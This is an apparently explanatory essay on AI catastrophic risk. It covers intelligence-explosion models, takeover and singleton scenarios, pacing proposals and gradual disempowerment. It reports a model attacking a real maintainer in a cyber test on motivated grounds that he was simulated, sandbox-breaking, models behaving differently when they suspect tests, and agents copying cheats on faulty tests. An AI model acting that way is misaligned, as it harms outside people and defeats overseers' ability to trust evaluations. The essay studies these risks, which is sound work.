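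The conditions of the test made this more likely. AISI had not expressly forbidden such uses of the internet, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If we treat the 43 runs as attempts at a single task, its incoherence was 79%, although it acted coherently throughout the worst run.

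One possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. The researchers took the model's summary of its work so far, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person, and let the model continue the task. With about four pieces of evidence, the model said more often than not, when asked separately about the situation, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

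The model often had poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In one case, it took dates in 2026 as a sign that its environment was artificial, although it was in fact 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish their tasks.

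The incident fits the argument from indifference fairly well. Mythos 5 showed no sign of wanting to hurt the maintainer, who was simply on its route to the data. The incident also supports Hernández-Orallo, because the model made a silly mistake in believing, on such flimsy grounds, that a real person was simulated. But the same model gave the right answer when asked, so it did not reliably act on what it could work out. It did not try to gain more power than the task required, so the incident is at most weak evidence for instrumental convergence.

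Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 new simulated scenarios to see how common such conduct was. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
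| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The attack rate rose from 0% to 7% to 32% as OpenAI's models became more capable, but Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5, so ability alone does not explain the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both had attack rates of 0%, but their reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have attacked if attacking had been easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or beyond its task.

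All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, in which the task is to attack systems, and serious cases seem to be rare elsewhere. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four other tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them not from such tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found no further case as severe. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four, so this one may also have missed cases.

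### When models suspect a test

Newer models also do better in other tests. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a sealed-off environment for running programs, and recorded how often they used files or login details from outside it. Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

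But the newer models are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while later Anthropic models raised it much more often. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

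If a model behaves better when it detects a test, we learn little from its test results about how it behaves otherwise. The fall in attack rates could be due to better training, better detection of tests, or both. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic attributes some of the improvement to training, while AISI says it can't rule out better test detection. Attack rates alone can't settle this, because they would fall under either explanation.

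Suspicion can also make test results look worse, because a model that believes nothing is real might do things it would not do to a real person. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. However, Mythos 5 used the belief that nothing was real to justify attacking a real maintainer, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad conduct seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation.

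Even if a model doesn't realize it is being tested, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Opus 5.5 made no attack in 300 runs, but a model that attacks once in every hundred runs on average would still have about a 5% chance of making no attack in 300 independent runs. These runs were not fully independent, because each scenario appeared three times, which weakens the evidence further. Even a rate well below one in a hundred would mean thousands of attacks over a few million similar tasks.

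Tests like these can refute sweeping claims. They show that high ability does not guarantee good conduct, that a machine can deceive people without malice, and that bad conduct does not inevitably get worse as models improve. It is much harder to learn from them how a superintelligence would behave, because it would presumably be better at recognising tests, and it would have opportunities that no present model has. An agent that behaves well because it would lose a fight may behave differently when it would win, and no one can safely test this by giving a superintelligence a real chance to take control.

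The same problem affects overall judgements of risk. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

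Limited capability is a good reason to think that today's models won't cause a catastrophe, but this reason gets weaker as models become more capable, and by definition it does not apply to a superintelligence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The review of the report was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it asked for no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

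## One system pulls ahead of all others

Weak machines have reason to leave people in charge, but machines might not stay weak for long if they took over improving AI. In the best-known takeover scenario, AI systems become good at AI research and build better systems, which do the research better still. The project furthest along pulls away from its rivals and gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to take control of the world. It uses this lead to become what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single decision-maker at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its position.

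A world democracy that could enforce its laws everywhere would be a singleton, just as a machine or a tyrant with that power would be. Bostrom thinks a good singleton could end arms races that no country can end alone. A bad one would be an existential catastrophe because nobody could ever remove it. In this scenario, the singleton is an AI system with its own goals.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom explained why the first step might be quick. He suggested that the speed of progress equals the effort put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by the system's *recalcitrance*, meaning how strongly it resists improvement. Effort grows slowly while people do the designing, but once the system does most of it, every gain in ability also adds to the effort. Bostrom thought going from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take decades, months or only days.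 If it took days, a rival a few months behind would still be at the start when the leader finished.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the bleakest version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow modern AI systems rather than design them, and so cannot choose the systems' goals. They conclude that a superintelligence built by anything like current methods would pursue strange goals and kill everyone in the process. They don't claim to know how it would win, but they expect it to, just as someone playing a top chess program can expect to lose without being able to predict its moves.

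The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A player with only a king cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled. A new AI system would start without an army or factories, although companies are already giving such systems access to computers, money and laboratories. How well the comparison holds depends on how much people have handed over to AI systems by the time one pulls ahead.

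*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, tells a similar story month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses each of its models to help build the next. The first speeds up its research by half, and a later one, Agent-4, by a factor of about fifty, so the company makes roughly a year's progress every week. China steals one of the models and stays only months behind. Then OpenBrain's staff discover that Agent-4 is pursuing its own goals, and the story splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, and the American and Chinese systems form a singleton by making a deal, rather than by one simply outrunning the rest. The machines kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, the company returns to a system it can monitor, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

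The authors' median forecasts were somewhat later than 2027 even when they published. In November 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were moving more slowly than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. A new model that the group released at the end of that year put the full automation of coding about three years later than its predecessor had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. This lower expectation weakens the scenario in a way that a later date alone would not, because it concerns how strongly AI speeds up its own development.

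### Whether each doubling comes sooner

Suppose that AI ability, on some suitable scale, takes 12 months to double, and that each later doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before. Five doublings then take about 40 months:

12 + 9.6 + 7.7 + 6.1 + 4.9 ≈ 40

If each doubling instead takes 1.25 times as long as the last, five take about 98 months. Ten doublings take about four and a half years in the first case and 33 years in the second. In the first case the total never passes 60 months, however many doublings we add, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*.

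Two effects determine which case we are in. Better AI supplies more research labour, which brings the next improvement sooner. But researchers find the easiest ideas first, so each improvement needs more labour than the last. Economists combine the two effects in a number, *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and extra researchers never duplicate one another's work, we can calculate the pace of progress from *r*. Each doubling of efficiency requires 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the last, but the automated workforce doing it is twice as large. The doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> ÷ 2 times as long. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the last, *r* is about 1.5, and if each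 takes 1.25 times as long, *r* is about 0.76.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate of *r* with published estimates from several fields. The last two columns of the table give the results of the formula above for these estimates, assuming the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Basis of the estimate | *r* | Range | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
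|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 | 81 months |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 | 55 months |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 | 48 months |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 | 46 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 | 35 months |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but language models are the only field whose whole range is above 1. They are also the most relevant field, so the evidence in the table favours acceleration but is not conclusive.

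Tadepalli thinks a single number leaves out something important, because it implies that enough weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough and to become cheaper to run fast enough.

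If AI takes over tasks too slowly, people become the bottleneck, as in the earlier example of the 100-hour projects. With 80% of research tasks automated and unlimited chips, output would again be limited to five times what people achieve alone if projects need tasks in fixed proportions. If projects can rely more heavily on the tasks AI does well, to the extent Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 62 times. If AI takes over tasks quickly but does not become more efficient to run, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and each gets too little AI labor.

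Tadepalli estimated both rates from recent data, including METR's finding that the length of software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every four months since 2023. The estimates were 3.45 for taking over tasks and only 1.07 for getting cheaper, where 1 is break-even for each requirement. Both requirements held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are rough and the model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments.

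Even if doublings keep getting shorter, the curve does not have to reach infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that every round of improvement takes time. Rewriting the software around a model may take seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. Unless these times shrink towards zero, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date.

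In the example where the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, the twelfth takes about a month. If no doubling can be shorter than that, ability doubles every month from then on. By month 60 it is about 65,000 times its starting level instead of infinite, which is still an explosion by any ordinary standard. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

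### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers, most of them might have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with an *elasticity of substitution*. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps research, however many researchers there are. An intelligence explosion would then happen only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, in which case human researchers could have caused one without automation.

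Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on leading AI companies. In their main estimate, thinking could replace computing power well enough for an explosion to be possible. In another estimate, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, thinking could hardly replace computing power at all. It is not yet possible to tell from the data which estimate is right.

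Better judgement could ease the shortage, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so programming skill did not affect the score. The models were compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, reaching the same scores with less than half the experimental computing power. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

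The efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If that continued, it would greatly ease a chip shortage. But the 95% interval for the figure of 2.3 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, and the sudden acceleration appears only in efficiency, while the models' final scores have stayed on their earlier trend.

TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, but in practice, choosing what to work on may matter more. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, but it suggests that models are still better at pursuing a question than at choosing one.

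Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. This removes one reason to think that AI cannot improve quickly without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so better algorithms may depend on chips for experiments. Past progress also combined the work of people and machines while companies' supplies of chips were growing, so it does not show what machines could achieve with a fixed supply.

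Outsiders cannot easily find out how much AI is already speeding up AI research and development. METR had unusually good access when it examined the question at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

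### The case against an explosion

Rendall and two other philosophers cite David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the two strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad thinks that such a dramatic claim needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders, including Bostrom, have not supplied it. He also gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, sustaining the growth in chip density now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Any essential input that machines can't quickly improve will limit overall progress, and hardware eventually reaches physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only steady gains in performance, for example at chess.

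Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, but his other reasons do not all count against the estimates above. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is already part of *r*, so an estimate above 1 means that better AI has more than made up for it. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure bottlenecks, with mixed results. Physical limits rule out endless growth, but they may be so far above human ability that they do little to reduce the risk.

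Bayesian Investor discusses a result of Hernández-Orallo's that resembles the point about steady gains. For at least one objectively measured kind of intelligence, equal gains require exponentially growing resources. For example, a program might look for the rule behind a series by trying every possible rule, shortest first. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of rules to try, so ten more bits mean about a thousand times as much work.

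Bayesian Investor again replies that we can infer little about power from such gains. The reviewer did conclude from the result that an explosion is plausible only if there is a large *hardware overhang*, a stock of existing chips that better software could use at once. But the book also led the reviewer to think such an overhang more likely. Companies could create one by moving chips from serving customers to research.

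According to Ord, both arguments face a further difficulty because whether progress is "steady" depends on the scale. Chess ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Measured by those odds, the same progress is exponential. Progress can also accelerate even if it requires exponentially more computing resources. If a score rises by one point each time those resources double, and the doublings come ever faster, the score also rises ever faster.

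The software engineer Ramez Naam makes a more practical objection. Intel has long used its best chips to design better ones, so it is already a self-improving system with more than human abilities, yet its growth slowed as it got larger. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding adds that if a million times as many programmers went to work tomorrow, the next bottleneck would be chips or energy. Many engines and power plants already reach 15 to 40% of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so their efficiency can double no more than once or twice.

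Intel's history is good evidence that feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. But Intel needed people for much of the design work and new factories for each generation of chips. Software that runs on existing chips needs no new factories, and machines might replace most of the people. The comparison is therefore more informative about the later stages of growth, when software improvements run out and further progress needs more hardware.

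### When a lead becomes decisive

An intelligence explosion would also turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose two projects follow the same accelerating path six months apart, with each doubling of capability taking 0.8 times as long as the last. After its first doubling, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. After five doublings it is 2.3 times as capable, and after ten nearly eight times. If each doubling instead took 1.25 times as long as the last, the leader would be only about 1.1 times as capable after five. A decisive advantage is therefore much more likely if progress accelerates.

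Being eight times as capable might still not be enough for a system to take over the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom discusses this case and suggests that human organisations hold back for reasons a machine might not share, such as caution about large gambles and disagreements among their members. However, a machine could also be cautious, and copies of a system might disagree if their aims had diverged.

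The lead would also have to last. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the worry that a superintelligence could help one state neutralise an enemy's nuclear weapons, either by finding the enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or by building a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures might defeat even a superintelligence. Other sceptics think that spies would soon steal any advantage, as in *AI 2027*, or that good ideas would still move slowly through procurement and production.

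These are good reasons to doubt that a short lead in research would quickly become military superiority. They are less reassuring about a danger that Rendall and colleagues emphasise, that a state might believe its rival is about to gain such superiority. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides could misjudge the balance and become quick to strike in a crisis. This could cause a war even if neither side ever had a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues also point out that the winner of the race might lose control of its own system, in which case no state would hold the advantage.

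### From intelligence to power

*The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016) credits humanity's success mostly to culture, whereas people often credit intelligence, which suggests that a more intelligent machine would be more successful still. In 1846, two British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. The crews were well equipped and their commander was on his fourth Arctic expedition, but all of them died. About fifty years later, the explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters there and survived because the local Netsilik Inuit taught him how. Generations of Inuit had gradually developed the clothes, snow houses and hunting methods that kept people alive, none of which a single person had invented.

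Levy concludes that a machine with great processing power and no culture would be less formidable than people fear. This is a good objection to a machine that works everything out in isolation, but today's models learn from human writing. They may still lack knowledge that nobody wrote down. In 1861, members of an Australian expedition copied the way Aboriginal people made cakes from nardoo seeds, but missed the step of roasting the seeds first. The cakes filled their stomachs and probably hastened their deaths. A machine could make the same kind of mistake with a factory or an army, though it could also learn from its failures if they did not reveal what it was doing.

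Levy accepts that machines could acquire culture, and thinks they would then have a reason to want people to flourish, because groups deliberate better when their members think differently. That reason holds only while people contribute something that a varied group of machines could not supply with fewer resources. Even then, the machines might need to keep only a few thousand people.

Some problems would remain hard for any intelligence. Ord gives the examples of predicting chaotic systems and other agents, and adds that even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely by about 40. A plan to control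 the world would probably fail if it depended on a detailed ten-year forecast of politics.

Gaining power does not usually require long forecasts. A general who can't predict a battle hour by hour can still win by reacting faster than the enemy and keeping reserves for surprises. A machine that thought much faster than people could revise its plan many times before they responded. The limits of prediction are therefore a stronger objection to scenarios that need a flawless advance plan than to those that rely on quick adjustments. Faster thinking would help less with experiments and construction, because it does not make a chemical reaction finish or concrete harden any sooner.

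A machine without hands could still try to get people to act for it, so it matters how persuasive it is. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford report that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Secret persuasion has worked much less well. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) describe an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 21.

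The two results are compatible, because AI seems to be very persuasive when it argues openly and much less so when it has to hide what it is doing. This is mildly reassuring, since other people can notice open persuasion and answer it. But even a one-point shift could decide a close election if it carried over to votes, and a machine might need to persuade only a few people in the right positions. Neither experiment tested anything like persuading an engineer to disable a safeguard, which most people would resist more strongly than changing their minds about economic policy.

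Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the debate focuses too much on whether a machine would escape control. A deep understanding of nature gives people power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might discover a cheap way to cause a catastrophe, or make an existing one much easier to use. Nielsen gives Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a group that might use such a method. The leaders of this Japanese cult tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and killed dozens of people with chemical weapons. They failed to do more harm partly because they lacked the competence, which a superintelligence could supply.

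If Nielsen is right, widespread access to a capable system without effective safeguards would be enough for a catastrophe, even without a singleton, a decisive advantage or a machine with its own aims. Building well-behaved systems would not solve the problem, because somebody could remove the safeguards or build a system without them. The usual reply is that institutions will adapt, as they have to most new technologies, and will have AI to help them. Nielsen accepts this for the short term but doubts that institutions can keep up with sudden jumps in ability. Experts can misjudge such jumps badly. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief military adviser, told him, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

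This argument also makes a singleton look more attractive, because a world in which anyone could cause a catastrophe might need an authority able to stop everyone. Measures against the danger Nielsen describes could therefore create the concentration of power that Bostrom warns about.

### Slowing the feedback

Several people at the leading companies now want to slow the process down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

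A fixed wait has little effect at first and much more later. In the accelerating example, if each doubling requires one new model, a three-month wait between models would stretch the first five doublings from about 40 months to 52, and the twelfth from one month to four. Because the wait does not shrink as the models improve, it would also set a minimum time between rounds, which on Ord's analysis rules out a singularity. But it would not limit how much each new model improved on the last, and a company might avoid it by taking many small steps, none of which produced a "much stronger" model.

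Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's own figures, but thinks loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could make a model much more capable without changing its loss.

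Tadepalli's model suggests a different target for regulators: the falling cost of running AI. Since both requirements must hold for an explosion, regulators could prevent one by slowing that fall alone. On the central estimate, they would need to reduce the return on research into efficiency by only about 6%, but if the true value were at the top of Tadepalli's range, the reduction would have to be 60%. They would also be holding back improvements that make AI cheaper for everyone, and an idea for a more efficient program is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

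Dean and Larsen, who helped write *AI 2027*, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) to regulate chips by having companies move computing power from research on new capabilities to other work, such as serving customers. In their example, the share used for that research falls from 66% to 20%. Companies would log every job run on their chips, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen admit that a basic version would be too easy to cheat, because a company could label research as something else, but they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

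Any such scheme needs better information than the public has now. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they divide their computing power. Ord would also have them report the time between model generations. These figures could reveal an acceleration early enough for people to respond, although Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove that an explosion is or is not under way.

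Critics attack the pacing proposals from opposite sides. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies are asking for rules that protect them from competitors. The companies may well benefit, but that does not show whether a wait would make an explosion less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. In their view, a 90-day wait would only delay the disaster, because it would not give anyone control over the machines' goals.

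Others fear that a country that slows down will lose to one that does not. Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race might provoke it into doing so. How much a country loses by waiting also depends on its lead. A country a year ahead could wait 90 days and still be nine months ahead, but a country only two months ahead would lose its lead unless its rival waited too. The second country would therefore want an agreement that both sides could verify.

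## Many machine agents crowd out human influence

People could lose control of the future without any AI system pulling ahead of the others or attacking anyone. Imagine that a shipping company lets an AI agent set its prices because the agent does this better than the managers did, and competitors have to follow. Banks do the same with loans, ministries with benefit claims and armies with supplies. People check the agents' decisions for a while, but they rarely find anything to correct, and nobody replaces them when they retire. Each step saves time or money. Decades later, machines run nearly everything, no one machine is in charge, and people who dislike the result have little to bargain with.

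Machine agents could crowd out human influence in two ways. Competition could favour the machines that spread best over those that serve people best. Institutions could also stop serving people once they can run without them.

### Selection among machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection does not require genes. It requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

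- *Variation*: individuals differ from one another.
- *Retention*: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

AI agents meet the three conditions for natural selection. They vary because companies adapt them to different jobs, they inherit traits because companies build new versions out of old ones, and successful traits spread because companies copy whatever works for their rivals. Selection could also work much faster on machines than on animals, because software can go through many generations in a year.

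Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be "selfish", by which he means only that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of people, whether or not they intend it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by another male, which makes the mother ready to mate sooner, so a gene for sparing all cubs would not last long. Similarly, if one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught, the second agent has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the less obvious example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. It is selfish in this sense because people end up with less control over what happens inside those systems.

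A small growth advantage, if it lasts, is enough for unscrupulous agents to outnumber honest ones. If 1% of agents are unscrupulous and their numbers grow by 5% more per generation than those of the honest agents, they will make up half the population after about 94 generations, which is about eight years at one generation a month. But if inspectors remove 5% of the unscrupulous agents in every generation, the advantage disappears (1.05 × 0.95 is just under 1), and the unscrupulous share slowly shrinks.

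The outcome therefore depends on who does the selecting. Dog breeders have long selected for friendliness, and most dogs are friendly. If customers and regulators reject agents that cheat, selection will favour honest ones. Hendrycks would reply that an agent can also spread by *appearing* useful, so people must be able to tell the difference. He would add that people will do less of the selecting once AI agents design other AI agents. He suggests countering the selection pressure by shaping the agents' motivations, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

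Hendrycks is skeptical of Levy's hope that machines would keep needing people for the variety they add. He argues that people would no more improve the machines' decisions than toddlers would improve the verdicts of an adult jury.

The economist Robin Hanson described an extreme case of such competition in *The Age of Em* (2016), which imagines an economy of human minds copied into computers. As *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises it, most of the population becomes short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, who work too fast for anyone with a biological brain to compete. If a copy of an excellent lawyer costs $2 an hour to run, no employer will pay much more than that for a lawyer who is no better.

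Nobody can copy a mind this way today, but Hanson's scenario is useful because it separates the effects of selection from those of misalignment. The copies start with human values, and competition still pushes them into lives that few people would choose.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested on a small scale whether bad conduct spreads among AI agents, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code that fooled the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

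Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, the agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Adding an AI reviewer reduced the spread of cheating but did not stop it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

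Agents seem to have treated acceptance partly as permission to cheat. Of 68 agents working alone that knew the check would accept any code that passed the tests, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do it. Seeing a teammate cheat also showed agents how to pass an impossible test, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

Vaid then planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%. But in the smaller teams, a warning helped much less once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, and 82% of the agents still cheated.

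A harmful practice thus spread among machines that seldom adopted it by themselves. But Lewontin's second condition, retention, was weak. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were much more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared (39% against 32%), and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid had also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

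The models also differed greatly. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw a test accept a cheat, it reported the faulty test. Customers who want honest code could choose such a model, and selection would then favour honesty. But they would first have to notice that the other models' code only appeared to work.

### Institutions that can run without people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every agent did what its owner asked. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to function, so a company has to pay its workers, and a government has to keep its taxpayers and soldiers reasonably healthy and willing. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If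 machines do the work, it ends, and strikes and votes lose much of their force too.

They call this process *gradual disempowerment* and distinguish two degrees of it. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of control over what happens. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

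The economy is the clearest case. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and most of them have money because they work. If machines take their jobs, consumers lose their wages and their influence over what companies produce. A firm that kept people in charge on principle might lose to a competitor that did not. The change can also come sooner if people expect it. Students who think machines will soon do accountancy will study something else, and employers will stop training accountants, leaving fewer people who can do the job.

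### Wages when machine labour gets cheaper

Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour, and a machine can do an hour of the same work for $80, a price that halves every year. Once the machine is cheaper than she is, no employer will pay her more than the machine costs. The table also shows what happens if she owns shares in the companies that run the machines, and those shares pay her $5,000 in the first year and 40% more each year after that.

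| Year | Machine's price per hour | Her wage per hour | Wages for 2,000 hours | Income from shares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $80 | $40 | $80,000 | $5,000 | $85,000 |
| 1 | $40 | $40 | $80,000 | $7,000 | $87,000 |
| 2 | $20 | $20 | $40,000 | $9,800 | $49,800 |
| 3 | $10 | $10 | $20,000 | $13,700 | $33,700 |
| 4 | $5 | $5 | $10,000 | $19,200 | $29,200 |
| 5 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $5,000 | $26,900 | $31,900 |

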